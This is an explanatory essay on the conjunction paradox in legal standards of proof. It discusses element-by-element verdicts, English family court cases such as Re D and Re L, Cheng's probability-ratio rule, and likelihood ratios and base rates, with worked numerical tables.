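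It is odd that premise 5 is more common in criminal instructions, since a wrongful conviction is usually worse than a wrongful award of damages. About 85 percent of American criminal trials end in a guilty verdict, so having to prove several elements does not seem to hold prosecutors back. Schwartz and Sober acknowledge that juries may be convicting on the elements alone. But research on jurors suggests that they build a story from the evidence and decide whether to believe it. They may then answer the questions about elements to fit that decision, which would mean they apply premise 6 whatever the judge tells them. Comparing verdicts from jurisdictions with different instructions could help show which premise juries apply.

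Allen and Lively deny that the law is ambiguous. The legal scholar Saul Levmore cited a Florida instruction under which jurors find for the defendant if the evidence does not support "the claim", which could mean the claim as a whole. Allen and Lively answer that Florida's courts have consistently required proof of each essential element. They also report finding no Florida case about proving the conjunction. Nance considered a federal instruction ambiguous as well. Under that instruction, the plaintiff must prove "every essential element", and the jury should find for the defendant if the proof of any element fails. Allen and Lively think the word "any" shows that jurors must take the elements one at a time.

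But all this wording fits premise 4 just as well. As Schwartz and Sober point out in reply to the same argument, a rule that a plaintiff loses if any element fails doesn't imply that the plaintiff wins if every element is proved. The Florida cases have the same limitation. One that Allen and Lively quote holds that a plaintiff must prove each element "in order to be entitled to a verdict", which is only a necessary condition. Allen and Lively's stronger evidence is the Florida courts' silence about conjunctions. If Florida's judges thought plaintiffs had to prove more than the elements, one would expect a court to have mentioned it.

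Allen does not conclude that juries should ignore the conjunction. He and Lively accept that deciding each element separately would produce too many errors if jurors reasoned as the probabilistic model assumes. They take the paradox as a reason to doubt that model, and they think the paradox does little harm given how trials work. Allen's theory, developed with Michael Pardo, is that jurors compare the explanations the two sides offer.

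### The argument that only the elements matter

Other scholars accept premise 5 and give up premise 6. Charles Nesson argued in 1985 that courts refuse to multiply the probabilities of the elements because they want the public to accept a verdict as a statement about what happened. He thought such a verdict deters wrongdoing more than one that sounds like a bet on the evidence. In his view, once jurors find an element probable, they should treat it as established and put any remaining doubt aside. This is the method Makinson called "quick and dirty", but Nesson saw discarding the doubt as an advantage.

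Nesson also argued that deciding each element separately selects the most probable story. If two independent elements have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both are true is 0.42. The other three combinations have probabilities of 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, so the plaintiff's story is more probable than any one of them. Schwartz and Sober reply that the defendant does not have to choose among those three. The plaintiff should lose if any of them is true, and their combined probability is 0.58. Edward Cheng later proposed a standard of proof that compares the plaintiff's story with one rival story at a time.

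Levmore defended deciding by elements differently, suggesting that the plaintiff's need to persuade several jurors to agree makes up for the practice's leniency. Allen and Lively object that his model does not match how trials work.

Lazic (2026) argues in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* that if the law requires each element to meet the standard individually, it is unclear why anyone should compute the elements' joint probability. He considers the choice of legal standard a matter of policy. Probability theory can describe the consequences of that choice but cannot explain it, just as it can give the odds of a blackjack hand but cannot explain why 21 matters.

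Those consequences are a good reason to compute the joint probability. A verdict is supposed to match what happened, whereas the number 21 has no purpose outside the game. Allen and Lively consider a large set of cases with two independent elements, each with an accurate probability of 0.6. If juries find for the plaintiff in all of them, about 64 percent of the verdicts will be wrong. The table extends their calculation to other probabilities and numbers of elements.

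| Number of independent elements | Wrong verdicts per 100 for the claimant, each element at 0.6 | Each at 0.7 | Each at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 64 | 51 | 10 |
| 3 | 78 | 66 | 14 |
| 4 | 87 | 76 | 19 |
| 5 | 92 | 83 | 23 |

Judging the whole claim also leads to mistakes, but fewer. In the cases with two elements at 0.6, it always favors the defendant and is wrong in 36 cases out of 100. With five such elements, it is wrong in 8 cases out of 100, compared with 92 for judging each element separately. These differences would be smaller if the elements supported each other. Even so, a legislature that adopts premise 5 gives up much of the reason for a threshold of 0.5, which is to share the risk of error about equally between the two sides.

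Lazic adds that the paradox disappears if jurors compare odds, but this calculation leaves out the cases where exactly one element is true. An element with a probability of 0.7 has odds of 0.7 to 0.3, and multiplying these odds for two elements gives about 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favor. This figure compares the probability that both elements are true (0.49) with the probability that both are false (0.09). The remaining 0.42 is the probability that exactly one is true. In the cyclist's case, the driver may have worked for the company but been careful, or been careless but worked for someone else. The cyclist should lose in either event, so the odds of her whole claim are 0.49 to 0.51, slightly worse than even.

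### Re D, Re L and Re A

Judges in English family courts decide the facts without a jury and give written reasons, which show how they deal with the problem. In *Re D (a Child)*, Mr Justice Mostyn (2014) had to decide whether a mother had deliberately turned off the oxygen supply of her seriously ill baby in hospital. A nurse had found the baby short of oxygen and concluded that the tap was off. Everyone in the case agreed that there were three possibilities: the nurse was mistaken and the oxygen was on, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had turned it off on purpose.

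The lawyer for the local authority, which had brought the case to protect the child, asked the judge, Mostyn, to decide first whether the tap was off. English law treats a fact as certain once a party has proved it on the balance of probabilities. Mostyn thought, with real doubts, that someone had turned the tap off and, as an example, put the probability at 0.55. If he then treated this as certain, the 0.45 probability that the nurse was mistaken would play no part in deciding who was responsible.

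To show why this was wrong, he supposed that if someone had turned off the tap, the probability was 0.6 that it was the student nurse and 0.4 that it was the mother. The three possibilities would then have these probabilities:

- **The oxygen was on:** 0.45
- **The student nurse turned it off:** 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33
- **The mother turned it off:** 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22

A judge who decided in stages would blame the student nurse, because 0.55 and 0.6 both pass the threshold, although the probability that she did it is only 0.33. If the figures for the two women were reversed, the judge would find that the mother had tried to kill her child, again on a probability of 0.33. Mostyn held that a judge must weigh the possibilities "in parallel, rather than in series", and he found the allegation against the mother not proved.

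In *Re L* (2017), Mr Justice Francis used figures to explain his actual decision. A ten-year-old girl had died at home from strangulation by a ligature, and the local authority sought care orders for the family's five other children. Francis put the probability of suicide at about 10 percent, and of an accident and a deliberate killing at about 45 percent each. He warned that nobody should regard the figures as accurate. Because the probabilities of suicide and accident added up to more than 50 percent, he ruled that the authority had not proved its case. Mostyn had multiplied probabilities rather than adding them, but both judges relied on the principle that an allegation is more likely true than not only if it is more probable than all the alternatives combined.

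The Court of Appeal overturned the decision. Lady Justice King (2018) wrote the main judgment in *A (Children)*, and the other two judges agreed. She rejected using percentages and adding up possibilities to apply the balance of probabilities. She relied on a 2013 judgment by Lord Justice Toulson, who wrote that a past event either happened or did not, so nobody can properly say there is a 25 percent chance that it happened. In her view, a judge should look at all the evidence and ask whether the case for believing that the event happened is more compelling than the case for not believing it.

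King also faulted Francis for giving no weight to the girl's other recent injuries when deciding how she died. The medical experts thought these injuries pointed toward an assault, and one had explained that an accidental death would have required two separate accidents, one for each set of injuries. King held that Francis had relied on the burden of proof before considering all the evidence together, and the court sent the case back for a new hearing.

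This criticism does not depend on her objection to percentages, because a judge who reasons with probabilities must also consider all the evidence. The expert's point about two accidents is itself an informal argument about a conjunction. Considering the other injuries might have raised the probability of a deliberate killing from 45 percent to above 50.

In *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend the reasoning in both cases. Ian Hunt is a statistician and Mostyn was the judge in *Re D*, so they admit to an element of self-vindication. They give Toulson the usual answer that such percentages are degrees of belief, like the 0.5 a person should give to heads when a fair coin has landed but is still covered.

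Hunt and Mostyn read the rest of King's judgment as a call for judges to look for the best explanation, and they object that she gives no guidance on what makes one explanation more compelling than another. They also argue that her test, properly applied, gives much the same result as theirs. A judge applying it compares the case for believing that someone killed the girl with the case for not believing it. The second case includes both accident and suicide, so the judge still has to consider those alternatives together. Hunt and Mostyn find numbers useful for catching contradictions, though they do not think judges must use them. They defend how Francis reasoned from his figures but leave open whether the figures were right.

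Adding up alternatives in this way works only if the list of possibilities is complete. In *Re D*, everyone agreed on the list, so the three probabilities had to add up to 1. In *The Popi M*, which the House of Lords decided in 1985, the owners of a lost ship blamed a collision with an unidentified submarine. Lord Brandon held that a judge cannot accept an improbable explanation merely because the others seem even less likely. Ruling out the alternatives proves what is left only when all the relevant facts are known, and here they were not. A judge in this position has to reserve some probability for causes that neither side has suggested.

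## Probability ratios between rival accounts

A claim with several elements can be false in several ways, and their combined probability is often higher than the claim's. In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, the law professor Edward Cheng (2013) proposed that a court should compare the plaintiff's account with each rival account separately instead of adding the rivals' probabilities together. His standard divides the probability of the plaintiff's account by the probability of a rival account, both given the same evidence. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff wins if this probability ratio is above 1 for every rival.

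### From the costs of error to a ratio

Statisticians usually test one hypothesis against another and rarely ask whether a hypothesis has a probability above some fixed figure. Cheng thinks juries do much the same when they choose between the stories the two sides tell. He derives his rule from the costs of deciding wrongly. Suppose that either the plaintiff's account or the defendant's account is true. A correct verdict costs nothing, a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff costs c₁, and a mistaken verdict for the defendant costs c₂. The expected cost of a verdict is the cost of a mistake multiplied by the probability that the verdict is mistaken:

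Expected cost of finding for the plaintiff = c₁ × P(defendant's account)

Expected cost of finding for the defendant = c₂ × P(plaintiff's account)

Finding for the plaintiff has the lower expected cost if

P(plaintiff's account) / P(defendant's account) > c₁ / c₂

Civil courts treat the two mistakes as equally bad, so c₁/c₂ is 1, and the plaintiff wins if the plaintiff's account is more probable than the defendant's.

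The usual threshold of 0.5 follows only if the defendant's account is just that the plaintiff is wrong. The two probabilities then add up to 1, so the plaintiff's account is more probable than the defendant's exactly when its probability is above 0.5. For example, the parties to a car accident case might agree on everything except whether the driver was speeding. But Cheng believes that in more complex cases jurors expect the defendant to explain what happened, not just dispute the plaintiff's story. The legal scholar Kevin Clermont objected that current law does not require defendants to offer a competing account. Cheng replies that if a defendant offers none, the jury will use the best one it can construct for the defendant.

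### The speeding driver and the neck injury

In Cheng's main example, a woman says that a driver was speeding and that the crash injured her neck. The driver denies speeding and says that she already had the neck problem. To win, she must prove both elements, speeding and causation. Cheng treats them as independent to simplify the arithmetic, while admitting that they probably are not. If her whole claim has to pass a threshold of 0.5, she needs a probability of about 0.71 for each element. Cheng finds it odd that the driver can make it harder for her to prove speeding merely by disputing causation as well.

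Suppose the evidence makes each element 0.6 probable. There are four possible combinations:

| What happened | Probability | Ratio of the plaintiff's account to this one |
|---|---|---|
| He was speeding and the crash caused the injury | 0.36 | (plaintiff's account) |
| He was speeding but the injury was older | 0.24 | 1.5 to 1 |
| He was not speeding but the crash caused the injury | 0.24 | 1.5 to 1 |
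| He was not speeding and the injury was older | 0.16 | 2.25 to 1 |

The plaintiff's account is more probable than each of the other three, so she wins. Her account and the one in the second row both include speeding, so its probability cancels out, and the ratio is 0.6 × 0.6 divided by 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.6/0.4, which is the odds that the crash caused the injury. The account in the last row differs from hers on both elements, so the ratio is the odds of speeding multiplied by the odds of causation.

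Charles Nesson had already noticed that the plaintiff's combination is the most probable one in such cases. But Cheng points out that Nesson nominally kept the 0.5 threshold, and a probability of 0.36 falls below it. Cheng instead applies the same test, a ratio above 1, to each element and to the whole claim.

The result holds for any number of independent elements and for stricter ratios too. Suppose each element has odds of at least k to 1, where k is 1 or more. Any rival combination agrees with the plaintiff about some elements and denies at least one. The probabilities of the elements they agree on cancel out, which leaves

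P(all elements true) / P(rival combination) = product of the odds of the elements the rival denies

This product has at least one factor, and every factor is at least k. Since k is at least 1, the product is also at least k. The conjunction is therefore at least k times as probable as each individual rival combination. Adding elements doesn't require stronger proof of each, which is a form of conjunction closure that a fixed threshold cannot provide.

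Conversely, if one element has odds below k to 1, the whole claim is less than k times as probable as the rival that denies only that element, so the whole claim fails. With independent elements, Cheng's test of the whole claim therefore always gives the same result as testing the elements one by one. It avoids the conflict between the two tests by making the test of the whole claim as lenient as the test of the elements.

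### Dependent elements and long claims

Cheng calls his result "entirely general", but his proof multiplies the probabilities of the elements, which requires the elements to be independent. If they depend on each other, the ratio of the probability of the plaintiff's account to that of a rival that denies only one element equals the odds of that element given that the others are true. These odds can be below 1 even if the element on its own is more probable than not.

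For instance, the earlier fraud case had two elements that make each other less probable: the seller knew that a statement was false, and the buyer reasonably believed it. Suppose the probabilities are:

- **The seller knew and the buyer's belief was reasonable:** 0.25
- **The seller knew but the buyer's belief was unreasonable:** 0.35
- **The seller did not know but the buyer's belief was reasonable:** 0.35
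- **The seller did not know and the buyer's belief was unreasonable:** 0.05

Each element has a probability of 0.25 + 0.35, or 0.6, so the buyer proves both. But the buyer's full account, at 0.25, is less probable than either of the two accounts at 0.35. Switching from thresholds to ratios therefore does not remove the conflict, because the buyer wins if the court compares probability ratios for each element but loses if it compares the full accounts.

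Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, object that it is far from obvious that speeding and injury are independent given the evidence. In that example, though, the dependence probably helps the plaintiff, because a faster crash is more likely to hurt someone. If there are only two elements, each with a probability above 0.5, and neither makes the other less probable, the plaintiff's account is still more probable than each of its three rivals. It is more probable than the two rivals that deny one element because the odds of each element given the other are at least as high as its odds alone, which are already better than even. It is also more probable than the rival that denies both, because the probability that both elements are false equals the probability that both are true minus the amount by which their two probabilities add up to more than 1.

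A long list of elements causes a different problem, even if they are independent. With five elements at 0.6 each, there are 31 rival combinations, and the plaintiff's account is at least 1.5 times as probable as any one of them. Yet its probability is only about 0.08. Similarly, the favorite in a 20-horse race may be more likely to win than any other horse and still probably lose.

Demanding a higher ratio does not prevent this. If twenty independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, their conjunction is at least 19 times as probable as each of more than a million rival combinations, but it is false with a probability of 0.64. The probability that exactly one claim is false is about 0.38, slightly higher than the 0.36 probability that all twenty are true. This 0.38 is spread over twenty combinations, so no single rival comes close to the conjunction.

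### Which rivals to count

The outcome therefore depends on whether a court may pool rival accounts, adding up their probabilities before making the comparison. Cheng allows pooling within an element but not across elements. The driver may argue that he was not speeding, which covers 39 miles an hour, 38, 37 and so on, but he may not argue that either he was not speeding or the injury was older. Cheng reasons that the jury is supposed to arrive at some narrative of the truth, and "one thing or the other" is not a narrative. Plaintiffs face the same restriction, so someone who sues for both breach of contract and negligence can't win on the ground that one of the two claims is probably right.

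Pooling within an element is clearly necessary. Suppose the probability that the driver was not speeding is 0.55, spread evenly over the eleven whole-number speeds from 30 to 40, so that each speed has a probability of 0.05. If the driver had to name one speed, the account that he was speeding, at 0.45, would beat his by 9 to 1, even though he probably wasn't speeding. But this is just as good a reason for pooling across elements, since a defendant could also lose there only because the rules split up the ways of not being liable.

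Like testing each element separately, Cheng's distinction between the two makes the verdict depend on how the law divides a claim. In the case of the ten-year-old girl who died at home, accident and suicide both contradicted a single allegation, that someone had deliberately killed her. Cheng's rule would therefore let a judge add their probabilities, as Mr Justice Francis did. In the case of the cyclist hit by a van, the driver might have been careful, or he might have worked for someone else. These possibilities contradict different elements, so a judge could not add their probabilities.

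According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rafal Urbaniak objected in 2019 that Cheng divides the defense into three accounts and never considers the simple negation of the plaintiff's claim. If each of the two elements has a probability of 0.6, the plaintiff's claim has a probability of 0.36 and its negation 0.64.

In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein similarly object that refusing to multiply the probabilities of the elements does not change how often a court's verdicts are wrong. Stein had once defended a similar solution, arguing that a plaintiff who proves each element is entitled to judgment on each, but he gave it up for this reason.

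The choice of rival can decide the case. With both elements at 0.7, the plaintiff's account has a probability of 0.49.

| Rival to the plaintiff's account | Probability of the rival | Ratio in the plaintiff's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Both elements are false | 0.09 | 5.4 to 1 |
| One particular element is false and the other true | 0.21 | 2.3 to 1 |
| At least one element is false | 0.51 | 0.96 to 1 |

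Lazic relied on a ratio of 5.4 to 1, which compares the plaintiff's claim with the least probable of the three rival combinations. Cheng requires the plaintiff to beat all three separately, so the deciding ratio under his rule is 2.3 to 1. Only Urbaniak's comparison, between the claim and its negation, includes every way the plaintiff could be wrong.

Allen and Stein make the same choice as Lazic in a second objection to Cheng. They imagine a plaintiff whose two elements have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. She loses under Cheng's rule because the second element fails. They think this ignores her overwhelming advantage on the first element, since her whole case has a probability of 0.36 and the defendant's has 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. But the defendant also wins if only the first element is true, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. This rival is more probable than her account, so she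 should lose on any of these comparisons except the one with the rival that denies both elements. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, cites Allen and Stein's article for the view that comparing accounts element by element leads to counterintuitive results. The example with 0.9 and 0.4 doesn't support that view, and the fraud case above is a better example.

Louis Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, also states legal standards as ratios, but he compares how probable the evidence is if an act was harmful with how probable it is if the act was benign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his argument as similar to Cheng's. Stefaniak and Urbaniak note that Kaplow does not discuss the conjunction problem, though they see no sign that he would treat it differently. There is some reason to think he would, since he explains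 that in many of his settings "benign" covers everything other than the harmful act, so it would include both a driver who kept to the limit and one who sped but hurt nobody. Cheng himself lists an earlier article by Kaplow among the conventional treatments, which compare the plaintiff's story with the possibility that it is false.

### When comparison is the right test

Di Bello presents the case for comparing accounts with an example. If the plaintiff's account has a probability of 0.4 and the defendant's has 0.2, the defendant wins under a threshold of 0.5, even though the plaintiff's account is twice as probable. Whether this result is as wrong as it looks depends on what makes up the remaining 0.4. If it covers other events for which the defendant would not be liable, a verdict for the plaintiff has a 0.6 probability of being mistaken. If it covers possibilities that both sides have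 agreed to set aside, the court can ignore it.

Di Bello thinks a fixed threshold can handle the second situation. The parties decide what to dispute, and the court should calculate probabilities only over the possibilities they have left open. If only the two accounts are open, their probabilities become 0.4/0.6 and 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67 and 0.33, and the plaintiff passes the ordinary threshold. This explains why comparing two stories often seems natural at a trial. Limiting the calculation to open possibilities does not help the woman with the neck injury, because the driver disputes both of her elements and would escape liability by defeating either. All four combinations of true and false elements are therefore open, and the probability that both elements are true is still 0.36.

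Cheng's own derivation supports pooling in the plaintiff's case. It began with a choice between two accounts, one of which had to be true. Here there are four possible combinations, and a verdict for the plaintiff is a mistake in three of them. If every mistake carries the same loss c, the expected loss is 0.64c from finding for the plaintiff and 0.36c from finding for the driver. A court that wants to minimize expected loss should therefore find for the driver, and the ban on pooling needs some other justification.

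Cheng concedes much of this. He writes that if trials are supposed to maximize social welfare, his focus on stories is "almost certainly suboptimal", because it makes jurors judge each story in isolation instead of making their best overall guess. He considers the rule correct if trials are meant to discover a single, stable account of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a threshold of 0.5 minimizes the expected rate of wrong decisions whatever the mix of cases, and the works it cites for a proof include a 2015 article by Cheng and Michael Pardo.

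Even a court that wants a single account need not make the defendant pay whenever the plaintiff's account is the most probable. It could report that speeding and a crash injury are the most likely combination of events and still rule that the plaintiff has not proved her claim. Cheng's rule combines choosing the most probable account with deciding who wins, which makes sense only if people would find such a ruling harder to accept than a larger number of mistaken awards.

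Comparing accounts also requires some minimum level of support. If, in the case of the lost ship, collision with a submarine had a probability of 0.02 and every other specific explanation had 0.01, the collision explanation would win by 2 to 1. Cheng avoids this by assuming that the plaintiff has already produced enough evidence for the case to go to a jury. If both sides' stories are ridiculous or unlikely, he expects the defendant to win whatever the ratio. But he does not say how unlikely a story has to be, so the standard relies on a second, undefined threshold.

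### Criminal cases

One way to extend the rule to criminal trials would be to demand a higher ratio, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, which puts c₁/c₂ above 1. If the ratio had to exceed 8 to 1, a prosecutor who proved five independent elements to a probability of 0.9 each would beat every rival account by at least 9 to 1. But the probability that all five elements were true would be only 0.59, leaving a 41 percent chance that the defendant was innocent of the charge.

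Cheng tentatively proposes that criminal courts are committed to keeping the rate of wrongful convictions within a set limit, rather than only giving that kind of mistake extra weight. At a limit of 0.05, they would convict at most one in every twenty innocent people they try. The best rule within this limit is the one that convicts the most guilty defendants. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, when there is one account of guilt and one of innocence, this rule is to convict if the evidence is more than k times as probable on the account of guilt as on the account of innocence, where k depends on the limit. The ratio of these two probabilities is called a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence is on each account, not how probable each account is given the evidence.

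The exact value of k depends on how often innocent and guilty defendants face evidence of each strength, which is very hard to find out. Cheng suggests that jurors may set it by intuition, and he thinks courts may be right to refuse to define reasonable doubt as 0.95. But a cautious value is easier to find. If k is 20, any evidence that leads to a conviction is less than a twentieth as probable on the account of innocence as on the account of guilt. Summed over all such evidence, this means that courts would convict innocent defendants at less than a twentieth of the rate for guilty ones, and so would convict less than 5 percent of innocent defendants.

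A criminal defendant may stay silent and make the prosecution prove its case, but this test seems to require a story from the defense. Cheng answers this objection by saying that the jury can construct its own accounts of what may have happened and compare each with the prosecution's.

A more serious difficulty is that limiting the share of innocent defendants a court convicts does not limit the share of its convictions that are wrong. Suppose a court tries 1,000 people and convicts 5 percent of the innocent and 80 percent of the guilty. If 100 of the defendants are innocent, it convicts 5 innocent people and 720 guilty ones, so less than 1 percent of its convictions are wrong. If 900 are innocent, it convicts 45 innocent people and 80 guilty ones, so 36 percent are wrong.

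## Likelihood ratios and the strength of evidence

A claim can have strong evidence and still be improbable. A DNA match might raise the probability that a particular man left a bloodstain from one in a million to one in ten. Hearing that the pilot slept well is much weaker evidence that a flight will land safely, and it barely changes the probability, which was already close to 1.

Likelihood ratios measure the strength of evidence, whether it is testimony, a bloodstain or a test result from an AI system. Some theorists want to base the standard of proof on them, partly because combining claims seems to reduce the support for them less than it reduces their probability.

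### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The probability that a claim H and some evidence E are both true equals P(H | E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E | H) × P(H). Setting these equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability, which leaves E out of account, and P(H | E) is the posterior probability, which includes it. The same rule holds for a rival claim R. Dividing the equation for H by the equation for R cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form:

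P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | R)] × [P(H) / P(R)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds. The posterior odds on the left are the probability ratio in Cheng's rule. If R is the claim that H is false, they are the ordinary odds of H.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an expert who testifies that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that an unrelated person's blood would match with a probability of 0.05. If the defendant left the blood, a match is practically certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If the other evidence puts the probability that the defendant left the blood at 0.01, the match raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of about 0.17.

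Someone who mistakes the 5 percent for the probability that the defendant is not the source will instead put the probability that he is the source at 95 percent. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. Giving the jury a likelihood ratio does not prevent it, since jurors can hear "20 times as probable if he is the source" as "20 to 1 that he is the source". *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a recent case in which the prosecution committed it.

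The rise in a claim's probability is a misleading measure of how strongly the evidence supports it. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, explain why, using figures from the evidence scholar David Schum. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.526, but it raises a probability of 0.9 only to 0.989. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the second rise is smaller because the probability was already close to 1. They also argue that the strength of the evidence should stay the same if an assessor adds an irrelevant fact to it, such as the result of a coin toss. Adding such a fact shrinks P(E | H) and P(E | R) by the same factor, and of the four basic ways to combine the two numbers (adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing), only division guarantees that the result doesn't change.

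Likelihood ratios are also easy to combine when several items of evidence bear on the same claim. If two witnesses each support the claim with a ratio of 4, and their testimonies are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. This would raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to about 0.94. If the testimonies are not independent, the assessor has to calculate the second ratio given the first witness's testimony.

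### Dawid's answer to Cohen

The elements of a legal claim often have separate evidence, so their likelihood ratios do not simply multiply. In 1987 the statistician Philip Dawid used likelihood ratios to answer Cohen, arguing that the difficulty about conjunctions disappears if courts measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Independent testimonies can together support a conjunction more strongly than each supports its own part.

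Suppose a claim has two independent elements, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and one witness testifies to each. Each witness would give this testimony with a probability of 0.8 if the element is true and 0.2 if it is false, so both likelihood ratios are 4.

1. The odds of each element rise from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.
2. Before the testimony, the conjunction had a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is odds of 1 to 3.
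3. After the testimony, it has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is odds of about 1.78 to 1.
4. The odds have grown by a factor of 1.78 divided by 1/3, or about 5.3.

The two testimonies together therefore support the conjunction with a likelihood ratio of 5.3, although each supports its own element with a ratio of 4. The conjunction is still less probable than either element because its prior probability was lower.

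The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, keeping both ratios at 4.

| Prior probability of each element | Each element after the testimony | Combined likelihood ratio | Conjunction after the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 10.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 5.3 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 4.2 | 0.95 |

Support for the conjunction is greatest in the top row, where the conjunction is least probable. Dawid is right about support, but a court deciding whether the plaintiff's claim is true needs the values in the last column.

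These ratios compare the conjunction with its negation. As with Cheng's rule, the result depends on which alternative the conjunction is compared with. The ratio is 16 against the possibility that both elements are false, and 4 against the possibility that only one particular element is false.

### When the combined ratio is lower

Dawid's result does not always hold, even for support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2019 proof by Urbaniak that the combined ratio can be lower than the individual ones, even though each item of evidence supports its own element. In a milder case, the combined ratio falls between the individual ones. If the prior probabilities are again 0.5 but the two testimonies have ratios of 4 and 2, the elements end up with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.67, and the conjunction with a probability of 0.53. The odds of the conjunction rise from 1:3 to about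 1.14:1, so the combined ratio is about 3.4.

If each testimony depends only on whether its own element is true, the combined ratio is at least as large as the smaller individual ratio. The combined ratio is the product of the two ratios, 4 × 2 = 8, divided by the average ratio over the ways the conjunction can be false. That ratio is 4 if only the first element is true, 2 if only the second is, and 1 if neither is. With priors of 0.5, these three cases are equally probable, so the average is 7/3 and the combined ratio is about 3.4. Other priors would weight the cases differently, but the average cannot exceed 4, so the combined ratio is never less than 2. The same reasoning works for any number of elements. Under this condition, support is therefore closed under conjunction, unlike probability, meaning that if every element passes a fixed threshold for support, the conjunction does too.

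The guarantee fails if the items of evidence overlap. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that both Ann and Ben entered a warehouse, and each independently had a 1/2 probability of going. The plaintiff offers a gate log as evidence against Ann and a camera image as evidence against Ben. Both show only that their shared car was there, which would happen if either or both of them went. The probability that Ann went rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a likelihood ratio of 2, and the same is true of Ben. But the probability that both went rises only from 1/4 to 1/3, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the standard required a ratio of 1.8, the plaintiff would prove each element but not the conjunction.

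Di Bello suggests assessing each item of evidence against the plaintiff's whole account, without giving separate probabilities to the elements. The likelihood ratios can then be multiplied, provided the items are independent both if the account is true and if its rival is true. This condition is hard to meet when the rival is the account's negation. In the example with two ratios of 4, each testimony supports the whole claim with a ratio of 2, and multiplying gives 4 instead of the correct 5.3. The testimonies are not independent if the claim is false, because good evidence for one element then suggests that the other is false. Di Bello uses the method only to show that a probabilist can assess a case as a whole, as Allen and Pardo do with explanations. He does not present it as a solution to the conjunction problem.

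### Leaving out the starting probability

A standard based on support alone would spare courts from having to choose a prior probability, which is difficult and can be unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starting a criminal trial at 0.5 is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Starting at one divided by the number of possible suspects works only if everyone agrees that somebody committed the crime. Demographic information might give a more accurate prior, but innocent people from some groups would then run a greater risk of conviction on the same evidence. Sullivan (2019) proposes that fact-finding should be a form of likelihood reasoning, replacing the usual theories based on probability or belief. Under such a standard, two defendants who face equally strong evidence would get the same verdict.

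Equally strong evidence can leave one claim probable and another very improbable. Taroni and colleagues retell an example from 1987 about a town with 10,000 men of suitable age, one of whom has committed a rape. Mineral traces at the scene show that the rapist is one of the 200 men who work underground at the local mine, and police find similar traces on a suspect's clothes. If all the miners carry such traces, the probability of finding them on an innocent man is about 0.02, so the likelihood ratio is about 50. But 199 of the 200 men with traces are innocent, so on this evidence the probability that the suspect is guilty is only 0.005. A court that convicted whenever the ratio exceeded 20 would convict any of the 200 miners who was brought to trial.

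Stefaniak and Urbaniak show, in their account of Kaplow, that a claim is more likely true than false only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the claim. If the prior probability is 0.5, any ratio above 1 is enough. If it is 0.01, the ratio must be above 99, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the ratio must be above 9,999. No single ratio can therefore replace a probability threshold in every case.

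This matters especially for long conjunctions, because each added element usually lowers the starting probability. Suppose twenty independent claims each start at a probability of 0.5, and separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises each to 0.95. Their conjunction starts at less than one in a million. The combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 586,000 for the conjunction, but raises its probability to only 0.36.

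One reply is to set the prior odds instead of ignoring them. Lazic thinks prior odds of 1 to 1 are appropriate in many cases, so that the evidence alone determines the posterior odds. Cheng assumes even prior odds for civil trials. But if the rival is the negation of the plaintiff's claim, a court cannot give even odds to each of two elements and also to their conjunction, unless the two elements are always both true or both false. Lazic adds that a court can count base rates, such as the number of possible suspects, as part of the evidence. That would correct the verdict on the miners, but it would bring back information that a standard of pure support was supposed to exclude.

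Sally Clark was tried for murdering her two sons. Both boys would be dead whether she had killed them or they had died naturally, so the bare fact of the two deaths has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds then depend on how rare two natural deaths in a family are compared with two murders by a mother. The pediatrician's figure of 1 in 73 million, even if it had been correct, was only for two natural deaths.

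Forensic scientists who favor likelihood ratios generally use them to report evidence and leave the prior to the court. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), for example, have the expert give the ratio and the judge set the prior. Taroni and colleagues also say that a defendant should go free unless the probability of guilt is very high at the end of the trial, so they do not treat strong support from the evidence as enough for a conviction.

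### The gatecrasher

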